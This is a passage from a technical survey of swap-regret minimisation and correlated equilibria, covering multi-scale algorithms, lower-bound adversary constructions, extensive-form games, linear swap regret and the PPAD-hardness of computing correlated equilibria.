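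The same idea gives an algorithm for someone who does not know the game and has to look up its losses one at a time. In a two-player game, each player's losses form a table with N² entries. The algorithm simulates both players. In each round, for each player, it samples s actions from the opponent's distribution and looks up the loss of each of the player's N actions against each sampled action. Averaging these losses over the sample estimates the player's loss vector, and s of order log(NT)/ε² makes all the estimates accurate to within about ε. The algorithm makes 2NTs queries in total.

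With Blum and Mansour's reduction, T is at least N log N, so this simulation takes at least as many queries as reading both tables in full. With the new algorithms, T is polylogarithmic for fixed ε, so the total is N times a power of log N. For m players, Peng and Rubinstein obtain a bound of mN(log mN)^(O(1/ε)) queries, with a running time of the same form. Such a game has about N^m entries per player, so the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium while reading only a tiny fraction of them.

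According to Peng and Rubinstein, this was the first proof that approximate correlated equilibria take fewer queries to find than approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games. Earlier work had shown that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require nearly N² queries.

There is a saving only when Ts is smaller than N. For ε = 1/2, this requires more than 30 million actions, even with the best constants and a single sample per round. In smaller games, reading the whole table and solving for an exact equilibrium takes less work.

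### Finding an equilibrium with little communication

Suppose instead that each player knows their own losses but not the other's, and the two want to find an approximate correlated equilibrium by exchanging as few bits as possible. In Peng and Rubinstein's protocol, only one player, here Row, runs the multi-scale algorithm. Each round has three steps:

1. Row draws a sample of order log²N/ε³ actions from its current distribution and sends the list to Column.
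2. Column finds a best response to the sample and sends back that one action.
3. Row calculates its own loss vector against Column's action and updates its copies.

Row's algorithm gives it low swap regret, and Column's swap regret is also low because Column plays an almost best response in every round. The record of Row's distributions and Column's actions is therefore an approximate correlated equilibrium. Naming an action takes log₂ N bits, so for fixed ε the total communication is polylogarithmic in N. The earlier method, based on Blum and Mansour's reduction, took about N log²N bits.

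At the end, only Row can write down the equilibrium, since Column has seen only samples of Row's distributions. Peng and Rubinstein add a step that makes the equilibrium small enough for Row to send in full. Because Column has played at most T different actions, sampling at random from Row's side gives an equilibrium that uses on the order of T² log N/ε² of Row's actions and is only slightly less accurate.

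Dagan and colleagues also derive sparse equilibria. They call a joint distribution k-sparse if it is a mixture of at most k distributions in which the players act independently. A mediator could carry out such an equilibrium by announcing a number from 1 to k, after which each player would draw an action from their own distribution for that number. Each round of play contributes one term to the mixture, so the new algorithms give an ε-correlated equilibrium with k a power of log N, in time polynomial in the size of the game. Previous efficient algorithms could achieve this only for coarse correlated equilibria, and needed k of about N for correlated equilibria.

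### Games with infinitely many actions

Blum and Mansour's reduction cannot be used with infinitely many actions, because it runs a copy of an external-regret algorithm for each action. TreeSwap can handle infinitely many actions if there is an algorithm whose external regret vanishes. Such an algorithm exists for only some infinite games. When losses are 0 or 1, it exists exactly when the game's Littlestone dimension is finite.

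A player's Littlestone dimension is defined using complete binary trees with a joint action of the opponents at every node. Each path from the root to a leaf prescribes a loss for the player at every node where it turns, 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. The dimension is the largest depth d for which some tree has, for each of its 2^d paths, an action of the player with exactly the prescribed losses. The dimension of a game is the largest dimension of any of its players. If each player has at most N actions, the game's dimension is at most log₂ N, because different paths need different actions.

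Two games in which each player names a whole number illustrate the range:

- Suppose a player loses 0 if the numbers match and 1 otherwise. The dimension is 1. In a tree of depth 2, the path that turns left at the root leaves only one possible action, the number at the root, and a single action cannot lose both 0 and 1 at the next node.
- Suppose the player with the larger number loses 0, the other loses 1, and both lose 1 if they tie. The dimension is infinite. A tree that searches for the player's number by repeated halving can be as deep as we like, and every path is consistent with some number.

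The second game has no ε-correlated equilibrium for any ε below 1/2, or even a coarse one. Under any joint distribution, each player could win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number, so each player's expected loss in an ε-equilibrium is at most ε. But in every play at least one player loses 1, so the two expected losses add up to at least 1, which requires ε to be at least 1/2.

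If the Littlestone dimension D is finite, some algorithm's average external regret falls to ε in about D/ε² rounds. TreeSwap turns it into an algorithm whose average swap regret falls to ε in (D/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds. Dagan and colleagues use this to prove that every game with finite Littlestone dimension has an ε-correlated equilibrium for every ε > 0. If all players used the second algorithm, their record of play would be such an equilibrium, so one must exist.

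Earlier existence results required finitely many actions, or a compact set of actions with continuous payoffs. Without changes to the set of whole numbers, the number-matching game meets neither condition, and nobody had known whether finite Littlestone dimension was enough. A similar result holds for losses between 0 and 1, using a version of the tree in which each node has a threshold and losses must lie above or below it by a fixed margin. The maximum depth must be finite for every margin.

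Because the bound does not depend on N, TreeSwap also applies to games such as poker, where the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### Bandit feedback

Dagan and colleagues adapt TreeSwap to bandit feedback, with regret scored on realised actions, in an algorithm called BanditTreeSwap. They stretch every time scale by a factor of N, so that even the fastest copy keeps its distribution for N rounds. In each round the learner:

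1. picks one of the K copies uniformly at random,
2. draws an action from that copy's current distribution, and
3. gives the observed loss to that copy alone.

Between updates, every copy receives at least on the order of N/K observations and uses them to estimate the losses of all N actions. It divides each observed loss by the action's probability, as Exp3 does, but first adds a small constant to the probability. Without this constant, rarely played actions would occasionally produce huge estimates, and the regret bound would hold only on average instead of with high probability.

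The resulting bound on average swap regret has three main terms, leaving out constants:

1/K + √(N log(NT)/T) + (log N)²/H^(1/6)

The first term comes from the telescoping argument, the second from the randomness of the drawn actions, and the third from the external regret of the copies. For fixed ε, N times a power of log N rounds are enough, which is a polylogarithmic factor above Ito's lower bound for a learner who sees every loss. Dagan and colleagues prove this for losses fixed in advance and note that the method extends to adaptive adversaries.

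However, the powers of the logarithm are large. The proof uses an H of order (log N)¹²/ε⁶, which is about 750 billion for 1,000 actions and ε = 1/2, ignoring constants. The earlier bandit bound that Dagan and colleagues cite, of order N² log N/ε², gives about 28 million rounds in the same case, also ignoring constants. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) also calls the algorithm impractical for large action sets, because its regret bound and its computation per round both grow as powers of N.

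## Lower bounds when the learner is scored on its distribution, 2023–2026

The lower bounds for realised actions, which reach √(TN log N), rely on adversaries that block overused actions. A learner scored on its distribution can escape these adversaries by spreading its weight evenly, so that no action is overused. To force large distributional regret, an adversary must make every unit of probability add to the regret, however thinly the learner spreads it.

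The two 2023 papers that introduced the multi-scale algorithms also found such adversaries. Peng and Rubinstein proved that some oblivious adversary forces an expected swap regret of order

min( T/log T, √(N^(1−o(1)) T) )

on every learner, where N^(1−o(1)) means N divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. While T is below about N, the average regret is therefore at least of order 1/log T. Bringing it down to ε takes e^(c/ε) rounds for some constant c, or about N/ε² rounds if that is fewer. Dagan and colleagues proved a bound of the same form with e^(c/ε^(1/6)) in place of e^(c/ε). Their adversary is more restricted, which makes their bound stronger in another respect.

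### A sequence in which good actions expire

Peng and Rubinstein arrange the actions in a tree. Every node above the leaves has K children, the leaves lie L levels below the root, and each leaf holds two actions, so N = 2K^L. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s = 1/(32(L + 1)), the adversary builds the sequence as follows:

1. It visits the leaves from left to right and stays at each for H rounds.
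2. An action that the adversary has not reached yet loses 1/2 − (L − k)s, where k is the number of levels one has to climb from its leaf to find a common ancestor with the current leaf. Actions close to the current leaf therefore lose slightly less than distant ones.
3. The two actions at the current leaf lose 1/2 − Ls, and in each round a separate coin flip for each may lower this by another s. One coin is fair. The other succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the adversary picks at random which action gets it.
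4. When the adversary leaves a leaf, its two actions expire and lose 1 in every later round.
5. After finishing any child of a node, the adversary skips the node's remaining children with probability 1/(2K). All actions below that node then expire together.

The adversary is oblivious, since it can make all its random choices before the first round. Its procedure also doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm, and a learner who knows the procedure still cannot avoid the regret.

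Here are the average losses for K = 3 and L = 2, which gives nine leaves and 18 actions, if the adversary skips nothing:

| Current leaf | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Leaves 5–6 | Leaves 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

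A learner could follow the adversary from leaf to leaf, but at each leaf it must guess which of two new actions has the better coin. It could instead wait on an action at leaf 9, which loses 0.50 until the adversary gets there. If the adversary visits all nine leaves, waiting causes little regret, because every possible substitute expires earlier. But with probability 1/6 the adversary stops after the first three leaves, and the learner would then have lost about 0.01 less per round by playing an action at leaf 3.

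### Why every distribution pays

In each round, the learner splits its probability among three kinds of action: those at the current leaf, those the adversary has not reached, and those that have expired. The proof shows that a large total weight on any one kind leads to large swap regret.

Telling a fair coin from one with bias Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² flips, but the adversary stays at the current leaf for only H = 1/(400Δ²) rounds. The learner therefore divides its weight between the leaf's two actions almost blindly. The function F sends both actions to the one with the better coin, which saves on the order of Δ/L per unit of weight.

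**Actions not yet reached.** Suppose the adversary is below a node c, and the learner has weight on an action i below a later sibling of c. Meanwhile, every unexpired action below c loses at least s less than i. If the adversary then skips the remaining siblings, F can send i to the last action below c. These two actions had equal losses before the adversary reached c, and both lose 1 after the skip, so nothing cancels the saving. The adversary skips with probability 1/(2K), whatever the learner has done, so the swap saves at least s/(2K) on average per unit of weight, which is of order 1/(KL).

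**Expired actions.** The last action in the tree never expires before the end of the sequence, and its loss is at most 1/2. Replacing every action with it lowers the loss by at least 1/2 per unit of weight on expired actions and raises it by at most 1/32 per unit of weight on other actions. If a third of all the weight is on expired actions, the net reduction is at least about 0.15 per round.

All these costs are proportional to probability, so a learner gains nothing by spreading its weight. The weights add up to 1 in each round, and over the whole sequence at least one kind of action receives a third of the total on average. If the sequence lasts T rounds on average, the expected swap regret is therefore at least of order

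T · min( 1/(KL), Δ/L )

For games with fewer rounds than actions, Peng and Rubinstein use a constant K and Δ = 1/20, so that H = 1. L is then proportional to log N, and each unit of probability adds about 1/log N to the regret. If T is much smaller than N, the adversary merges actions by giving them identical losses until about T distinct actions remain, which changes the added regret to 1/log T. For games with more rounds than actions, the adversary stays at each leaf for H = T/N rounds. Δ is then of order √(N/T), and the regret is close to √(NT).

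Skipping shortens the sequence, which is why the theorem has N^(1−o(1)) instead of N. When K is large, the adversary visits about 79% of a node's children on average, so a tree with L levels yields about 0.79^L of the full number of rounds. A tree with fewer levels loses a smaller fraction of the rounds but needs a larger K, which makes each skip less likely and the penalty for waiting smaller. Even with the best compromise, the sequence is shorter by a factor that grows faster than any power of log N when T is close to N.

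The loss in the lower bound disappears when T is much larger than N. Once T is at least N³, the adversary can use a single level, with N/2 leaves directly below the root. The learner then loses order 1/N per unit of weight by waiting, and at most that order by playing at the current leaf. Peng and Rubinstein's argument therefore gives regret of order √(NT). By the same calculation, for any fixed a > 0, a fixed number of levels is enough whenever T is at least N^(1+a), with a constant that depends on a.

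The constants in the proof are very small. With K = 2, H = 1 and about a million actions, the sequence lasts about 41,000 rounds on average, and the proof guarantees only that total swap regret is at least about 0.05. The theorem shows how regret must grow, but it doesn't rule out a practical algorithm with low regret for games of this size.

### The binary tree with twin actions

Dagan and colleagues use a binary tree of depth D in which every node, not just every leaf, has two actions of its own, which we call twins. The adversary again moves from leaf to leaf. While it is at a leaf, only actions on the path from the root to that leaf lose less than 1. At a node of depth d on the path, one twin loses 1 − d/(2D). At the leaf itself, a coin flip in each round decides which twin loses 0.

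The simplest version of this idea, with one action per node, does not work. Suppose a node v is on the path for 200 rounds and its left child is on the path for only the first 100. Compared with losing 1 per round, a learner who plays v throughout saves d/(2D) in each of the 200 rounds. Playing the left child would have saved (d + 1)/(2D) per round, but only in the first 100 rounds. The learner would have regret for playing v if the game stopped after 100 rounds, but the next 100 rounds cancel it.

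Twins prevent the cancellation. When the path moves from v's left child to its right child, the adversary replaces v's action with its twin with probability 1/2, and the original loses 1 from then on. If this happens and the left child's action has not been replaced in the same way, the left child's action would have lost 100/(2D) less than v's. The learner cannot predict either event, so each unit of weight on v during the first quarter of its time on the path adds at least 1/(8D) to the swap regret on average.

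Weight that the learner puts on v later also adds regret, but gains from having played v earlier may partly offset it. The proof therefore treats the four quarters and the time after v leaves the path, or before it joins, as five separate periods. It bounds the regret from each period below by a term in that period's weight, minus a multiple of the weight in the earlier periods. Combining the five bounds loses a factor of D each time, so the proof guarantees only about 1/D⁵ of regret per unit of probability. This gives an average regret of at least order 1/log⁵T when N is at least of order T, so reaching an average regret of ε takes at least e^(c/ε^(1/5)) rounds.

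The amounts by which losses fall below 1 add up to (D + 3)/4 in each round. Dividing them all by this number makes the sum at most 1 but introduces one more factor of D, which leads to the exponent 1/6. This restriction on the sum matters for games with very large action sets. In the number-matching game from the previous section, an opponent who randomises produces such losses, because the amounts below 1 are the opponent's probabilities. This game has Littlestone dimension 1, so external regret falls to ε in about 1/ε² rounds however many numbers there are. When there are enough numbers, reducing swap regret to ε takes at least e^(c/ε^(1/6)) rounds. TreeSwap's guarantee for this game is (1/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds, and by the lower bound, exponential dependence on a power of 1/ε is unavoidable even where external regret is very easy to control. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial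 Bandits* cites a later lower bound for games with several moves, such as poker.

### Blocking actions by weight

Dagan and colleagues obtain a better exponent with an adaptive adversary that reuses Blum and Mansour's idea of blocking. There are T actions arranged in a row of pairs. In round t the t-th pair has the smallest losses, earlier pairs have the maximum loss, and the losses of later pairs rise by one step each time their distance from the current pair doubles. A small random extra loss on one member of the current pair penalises a learner that follows the best pair.

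Without blocking, a learner could play one distant action throughout and have almost no regret. The adversary therefore adds up the probability that the learner has put on each pair, separately for each range of distances, which it can do without seeing any draws. If any of a pair's totals reaches 1/(32 log₂(T/2)), the adversary blocks the pair by giving it the maximum loss from then on. This threshold is a small fraction of the total probability the learner assigns in a single round, so even a learner who plays all T actions equally often exceeds it for most of them.

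The resulting average regret is at least of order 1/log³T, so reaching average regret ε takes at least e^(c/ε^(1/3)) rounds. This bound improves on the paper's two bounds for oblivious adversaries, but Peng and Rubinstein's bound has a better exponent and holds even when the adversary is oblivious.

The next table compares the bounds. The third column applies when N is at least of order T, and the last when ε is much smaller than 1/log N.

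| Lower bound | Adversary | Average regret | Rounds, large N | Rounds, small ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Rubinstein | oblivious | 1/log T | e^(c/ε) | N^(1−o(1))/ε² |
| Dagan and colleagues, twins | oblivious | 1/log⁵T | e^(c/ε^(1/5)) | N/(ε² log¹⁰N) |
| Dagan and colleagues, twins with bounded sum | oblivious | 1/log⁶T | e^(c/ε^(1/6)) | N/(ε² log¹²N) |
| Dagan and colleagues, blocking | adaptive | 1/log³T | e^(c/ε^(1/3)) | N/ε², up to powers of log N |

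The two papers' lower bounds are each stronger in a different range, although Peng and Rubinstein call them equivalent. Peng and Rubinstein's bound comes much closer to the multi-scale algorithm's number of rounds when N is very large. The bounds of Dagan and colleagues are tight up to powers of log N when ε is small, and only these bounds cover losses with a bounded sum.

### The remaining gap under full information

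The best algorithms are Blum and Mansour's reduction, which needs on the order of N log N/ε² rounds, and the multi-scale algorithm, which needs (log N/ε²)^(O(1/ε)). The table compares these with the strongest lower bounds. It omits constant factors, including those in the boundaries between rows. In the table, a is any fixed positive number.

| Average regret ε | Rounds that every learner needs | Rounds that are enough | Gap |
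|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed while N grows | log N | (log N)^(O(1/ε)) | the power of log N |
| From log log N/log N up to a constant | e^(c/ε) | (log N/ε²)^(O(1/ε)) | a factor of order log log N in the exponent |
| From 1/log N to log log N/log N | e^(c/ε) | N log N/ε² | up to nearly a factor of N |
| From 1/log⁵N to 1/log N | N^(1−o(1))/ε² | N log N/ε² | N^(o(1)) |
| From N^(−a) to 1/log⁵N | N/(ε² log¹⁰N) | N log N/ε² | log¹¹N |
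| Below N^(−a) | N/ε² | N log N/ε² | log N |

The log N entry in the first row comes from external regret, which needs log N/ε² rounds for every ε. For a million actions, the boundaries log log N/log N and 1/log N are about 0.19 and 0.07.

The gap looks much smaller if we fix T and ask how low the average regret can be. For T between a suitable power of log N and N, a multi-scale algorithm tuned to T has average regret of order log log N/log T, while the lower bound is of order 1/log T. The two differ by a factor of log log N, which is about 2.6 for a million actions and 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰. But regret of order 1/log T falls so slowly that halving it requires squaring T. A factor of log log N in the regret therefore becomes a factor of log log N in the exponent of the number of rounds, and near ε = log log N/log N this is the difference between N^(o(1)) and N rounds.

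Dagan and colleagues identified two differences between their upper and lower bounds for large N. The upper bound has log N in the base of the power, and its exponent is 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(1/3). Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound removes the difference in the exponent. It is still open whether log N belongs in the base, or whether some algorithm needs only about e^(c/ε) rounds plus a fixed power of log N.

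No work up to early December 2026 appears to have narrowed this gap. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) still cites the 2023 lower bounds for losses without special structure. It also shows that swap regret can be as low as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the actions are the points of an interval and the losses are convex with bounded slope, even though there are infinitely many actions. The hard sequences need losses that jump between neighbouring actions, so that an expired action loses 1 while its neighbour loses 0.47.

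The lower bounds also assume that the losses can be arbitrary, so they do not limit the fast self-play algorithms.

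## Very large action sets: what can be learned and computed, 2008–2026

In the lower bounds for N actions, the adversary sets each action's loss separately. In a game with many moves, each action is a complete plan for the game, and similar plans have similar losses. A learner might be able to exploit this structure, and usually has to, because there are too many plans to list.

### Games with hidden information

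An extensive-form game is a tree in which players and chance take turns, and players may not see everything that has happened. Poker is the standard example. A strategy specifies one move for every situation the player can tell apart. A player who receives one of 52 cards and then either bets or checks has two possible moves for each card, and therefore 2⁵² strategies, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

A strategy has a much shorter description. For this player there are only 104 endings, one for each card and move, and a list of 104 zeros and ones shows which endings the strategy permits. Let d be the length of this list. Each entry is 0 or 1, so N is at most 2^d. The expected loss of a strategy is a weighted sum of its d entries, so it is linear in them.

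The multi-scale algorithms of 2023 suit such games because their number of rounds depends on log N, which is at most d. They reach average swap regret ε in d^(O(1/ε)) rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and each round takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Peng and Rubinstein call this a polynomial-time approximation scheme for correlated equilibria of extensive-form games, meaning that the running time is polynomial for every fixed ε, but the degree of the polynomial grows with 1/ε. With the best constants, the card game takes about 270 million rounds for ε = 1/2 and about 10⁵⁸ for ε = 0.1. Blum and Mansour's reduction would take only about 10¹⁹ rounds for ε = 0.1, but each round would take at least 10³¹ operations.

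### Exponentially many rounds for small ε

Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that some exponential dependence is unavoidable. In certain games, no learner can guarantee average swap regret ε in fewer than

exp( c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)) )

rounds, for some constant c. This rules out any algorithm whose number of rounds is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, even one with unlimited computing power. The adversary is oblivious.

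The proof starts from the version of Dagan and colleagues' binary-tree adversary that gives one action a loss of 0 in each round and all the others a loss of 1. An adversary in a game tree cannot single out one strategy in this way, because two strategies that differ in only one situation have almost the same loss. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this problem with a simple game. The learner picks one of k groups, the opponent picks one of n questions, and the learner answers yes or no. A strategy is therefore a group and a list of n answers.

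The adversary represents each action of the original problem by a random list of answers in one of the groups. When the original adversary favours an action, the new adversary's reward to the learner is the share of answers that agree with that action's list minus the share that disagree. With 10,000 questions, two random lists typically agree on between 4,900 and 5,100, so a strategy that matches one list perfectly gains at most about 0.02 from another. Exponentially many lists can be nearly unrelated in this way.

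The learner cannot match a list before it first appears, except by luck. After that, a strategy whose reward against the list is β behaves like a mixture that plays the original action with probability β and otherwise plays an action that never wins. If a strategy partly matches several lists in its group, only the last one matters, because the adversary goes through each group in a fixed order. Any learner in the game tree therefore yields a learner for the original problem with nearly the same swap regret, and that regret is at least of order 1/log⁶T.

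The number of groups k is of order log T, so the regret is of order 1/k⁶. Chance agreements between lists must be smaller than this, which requires n to be of order k¹³. Since d is proportional to kn, it is of order k¹⁴, which is where the power 1/14 comes from.

The theorem gives only a weak lower bound for games of realistic size. Even if c were 1, the bound for a tree with 10¹⁴ endings would be only about 22,000 rounds. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether a similar bound holds for Bayesian games in which each player moves once, and whether players who all use suitable algorithms could reach a correlated equilibrium faster.

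### Φ-regret and fixed points

A learner can avoid the exponential cost by competing with fewer replacements. Let X be the set of strategies, including mixed ones, and let Φ be a set of functions from X to X. If the learner plays x_t in round t, its Φ-regret is

R_Φ = max over φ in Φ of Σ_t [ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(φ(x_t))]

Φ-regret is external regret when Φ contains only the constant functions, and swap regret when Φ contains all functions. If every player's average Φ-regret is at most ε, their record of play is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by applying a function in Φ to their actions.

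Gordon, Greenwald and Marks gave a general method for keeping Φ-regret low in 2008. It runs an external-regret algorithm whose "actions" are the functions in Φ. In each round:

1. The algorithm recommends a function φ_t.
2. The learner finds a fixed point of φ_t, a strategy x_t with φ_t(x_t) = x_t, and plays it.
3. After seeing ℓ_t, the learner charges every function φ the loss ℓ_t(φ(x_t)).

Because x_t = φ_t(x_t), the Φ-regret equals the external regret of the algorithm over Φ, as in the conversions for internal and swap regret. In Blum and Mansour's reduction, φ_t is the matrix Q_t and the fixed point x_t is its stationary distribution.

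The method needs a fixed point in every round, which may be hard to find if φ_t is not linear. When losses are linear, the learner can instead use a distribution over strategies, as long as applying φ_t to each strategy leaves their average almost unchanged. It can find one by applying φ_t repeatedly and playing a random member of the resulting sequence, much as it can approximate a stationary distribution. The method also needs a fast external-regret algorithm over Φ, which is harder to obtain.

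### Linear replacements

Linear swap regret uses the affine functions from X to X, which multiply a strategy by a matrix and add a constant vector. With N listed actions, an affine function is fixed by where it sends each action, so linear swap regret is the same as swap regret. In larger games it is weaker than swap regret but still covers many useful deviations.

Pollatos and Marchesi discuss an example in which a student, who is either good or bad, sends a professor the signal A or B. A device picks a signal at random for each type, independently, and tells the professor to accept only the good type's signal. A bad student who obeys is accepted half the time, and would do no better by always switching signals. But the student receives the signals for both types, so a bad student can send the good type's signal and always be accepted. This raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to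 5. The deviation is linear because it copies the plan's entries for the good type into those for the bad type.

The student's four plans, (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) and (B,B), are the corners of a square. Any affine function that leaves three corners unchanged also leaves the fourth unchanged. Linear swap regret therefore excludes replacements that change only one of the four plans, although swap regret includes them.

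The next table compares the numbers of rounds that Daskalakis and colleagues list for extensive-form games, leaving out constants. The example is the card game with ε = 0.1, and its last entry is the 10⁵⁸ given above.

| Allowed replacements | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant functions (external regret) | d/ε² | 10,400 |
| Affine functions (linear swap regret) | d²/ε² | 1.1 million |
| All functions (swap regret) | d^(O(1/ε)) | 10⁵⁸ |

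### Linear swap regret on general convex sets

An affine function from a d-dimensional set X to itself has d(d + 1) coefficients. The method of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, with a suitable external-regret algorithm, therefore gives linear swap regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. But the learner must work with the set of all such functions. This is easy when a short list of inequalities describes X, as in an extensive-form game. It can be intractable when the learner has access to X only through an oracle that returns the best point for a given loss vector.

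Daskalakis, Farina, Fishelson, Pipis and Schneider found the first efficient algorithm for general convex sets in 2025. Its regret is at most of order d⁴√T, and it calls the ellipsoid method in each round, which searches for a solution by repeatedly shrinking a region known to contain it. In their 2026 paper on response-based approachability, Anagnostides and colleagues reduced the bound to order d√T with a simpler algorithm. Leaving out constants, this lowers the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε = 0.1 when d = 100 from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶.

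The new algorithm uses a framework that Bernstein and Shimkin developed in 2015 from Blackwell's theory, and it never handles the set of affine functions. The record of a round consists of the loss vector ℓ_t and all products of an entry of ℓ_t and an entry of x_t. The average record determines the linear swap regret, because the loss after any affine replacement is a linear function of the record. The target set contains the records in which the learner plays a best response to the loss vector, and all averages of such records. No affine replacement lowers the loss for a record in this set. The regret per round is therefore at most the distance from the average record to the target set, times a factor that depends on the size of the affine functions.

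Blackwell's own method needs the nearest point of the target in every round, which can be hard to compute here. The response-based algorithm instead builds its own sequence of target points. Let U be the sum of all past records minus the sum of the target points so far. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Solve a game of pure conflict against an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses x, the opponent chooses a loss vector ℓ, and the learner pays the inner product of U with the record of (ℓ, x).
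2. Play the optimal x_t from this game, and keep the opponent's optimal vector ℓ*_t.
3. Take as the new target point the record of ℓ*_t and a best response to it. After seeing the true ℓ_t, add to U the true record minus this target point.

Let v be the value of the game in step 1. Since x_t is optimal, the inner product of U with the true record is at most v, whatever ℓ_t is. Since ℓ*_t is optimal, the inner product of U with the record it produces is at least v for any strategy, including the best response. The vector added to U therefore never has a positive inner product with U. The squared length of U grows by at most a constant per round, so its length is at most of order √T, and the distance from the average record to the target is at most of order 1/√T.

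For example, suppose the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and loses ℓx, where ℓ is also between −1 and 1. Each record is the pair (ℓx, ℓ). In the first two rounds, the learner plays 0, ℓ is 1, and the target points are (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Then U = (0, 2) − (−1, 1) = (1, 1). In round 3 the learner's payment in the imaginary game is ℓx + ℓ = ℓ(x + 1), which is zero for every ℓ if x = −1. The learner therefore plays −1, which is also the best response to the losses so far.

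The regret bound also depends on the lengths of the strategies, loss vectors and affine functions, which vary with the choice of coordinates. Rescaling the coordinates does not change the regret, so the algorithm first stretches X until an ellipsoid fitted to it becomes a ball. This makes the bound d√T. Finding this stretch may take very long on some sets, and the running time that Anagnostides and colleagues state does not include that time.

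They also proved a matching lower bound of order d√T when T is at least of order d⁴. In their example, each strategy has two parts, and the adversary forces the learner either to incur large regret in the first part or to keep moving it among many corners. An affine function can use the information these movements contain about the round to improve the second part. For d listed actions, by contrast, Blum and Mansour's algorithm has regret of order √(Td log d).

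The response-based algorithm also keeps profile swap regret low, so an opponent cannot exploit the learner. The algorithm extends to nonlinear replacements that depend linearly on a polynomial number of features of the strategy, such as products of a few of its entries.

### Self-play in polyhedral games

When all players learn, their losses are predictable, so linear swap regret can also grow more slowly than √T. In November 2026, Pollatos and Marchesi obtained regret of order T^(1/3), times a polynomial in the length of the game's description, for games whose strategy sets are polytopes described by inequalities. For extensive-form games, they obtained order n²M⁴ log T, where n is the number of players and M is the largest number of endings for any player.

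Their algorithm combines the fixed-point method with optimistic learning and the log barrier, as the 2022 algorithm for N actions does. The learner's affine functions change slowly, but their fixed points might still jump. In a general polytope, the algorithm stabilises the fixed points by mixing each function with a weak pull of strength γ towards a reference strategy. This pull adds up to about γT to the regret. Keeping the fixed points stable adds a second term, which a direct estimate puts at 1/γ, and balancing the two terms only recovers √T. Pollatos and Marchesi's sharper analysis reduces the second term to about 1/√γ, and γ = T^(−2/3) then gives T^(1/3). Extensive-form games need no pull, because the structure of the tree keeps the fixed points stable.

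Because of the factor M⁴, the logarithmic bound is smaller than d√T only after many rounds. With two players and 104 endings each, n²M⁴ is about 470 million, and the number of rounds needed, leaving out constants, is about 3 × 10¹⁶.

### Large action sets with bandit feedback

With N unrelated actions, a bandit learner needs at least on the order of N rounds, because the loss of one action gives no information about the others. In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses up to m of d elements each round, such as the roads that make up a route, and sees only their total reward. Choosing 10 elements out of 100 gives about 17 trillion actions, but these actions are related, because those that share elements also share the rewards of those elements.

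*Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* adapts the multi-scale algorithm to this setting. The learner plays the average of the copies' distributions and, from the observed total, estimates the reward of every element by a form of least squares. All copies then update on the same estimate, whereas BanditTreeSwap gives each observation to a single copy. Against an oblivious adversary, the average swap regret is of order

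log(d log T) / log T

With 100 elements, this expression is about 0.52 after a million rounds and 0.29 after a trillion. For many common problems, such as choosing routes, spanning trees or sets of fixed size, each round takes time polynomial in d and m.

The lower bound for extensive-form games also applies when the learner may choose at least d^(12/13) elements. Average regret is then at least of order 1/log⁶T until T is exponential in d^(1/14), so no algorithm can have regret T^p with p < 1 over a polynomial number of rounds.

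### Computing an equilibrium directly

Limits on learning don't rule out faster algorithms that take the whole game as input. When all of a game's actions are listed explicitly, a correlated equilibrium is a solution of a linear programme, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended this result in 2008 to many games with a large number of players, as long as each player has few actions. In extensive-form games the linear programme has exponentially many variables and constraints, and they left the complexity of that case open.

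Nash equilibria are believed to be harder to compute, even with listed actions. The evidence comes from the complexity class PPAD, which is defined by a search problem on a huge network made of one-way paths. A short program gives the previous and next node of any node. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of some path or another start. A solution must exist because a path in a finite network must end, but following it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains all search problems that reduce to this one, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

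Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. So is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function from a cube to itself, where Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. Farina (2024) points out in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that every known proof that Nash equilibria exist uses Brouwer's theorem. Correlated equilibria seemed different because they form a convex set, and the standard methods for proving PPAD-hardness don't work with convex sets of solutions.

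In October 2026, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that for every C ≥ 1 there is a constant c such that finding a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium that uses at most d^C pairs of strategies is PPAD-hard. This holds even for two-player games in which each player picks a point in the d-dimensional unit cube and has a loss that is convex and quadratic in that point.

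### From correlated equilibria to fixed sets

The hard game is an imitation game. Given a function f from the cube to itself, player 1 picks x and loses the squared distance between x and y, while player 2 picks y and loses the squared distance between y and f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f.

In a correlated equilibrium, a player who is told to play x knows only the distribution of y given x. Under squared loss, the best response is the mean of that distribution. Each recommended x is therefore an average of recommended y's, and each recommended y is an average of values f(x). So each recommended x is an average of values of f at recommended points.

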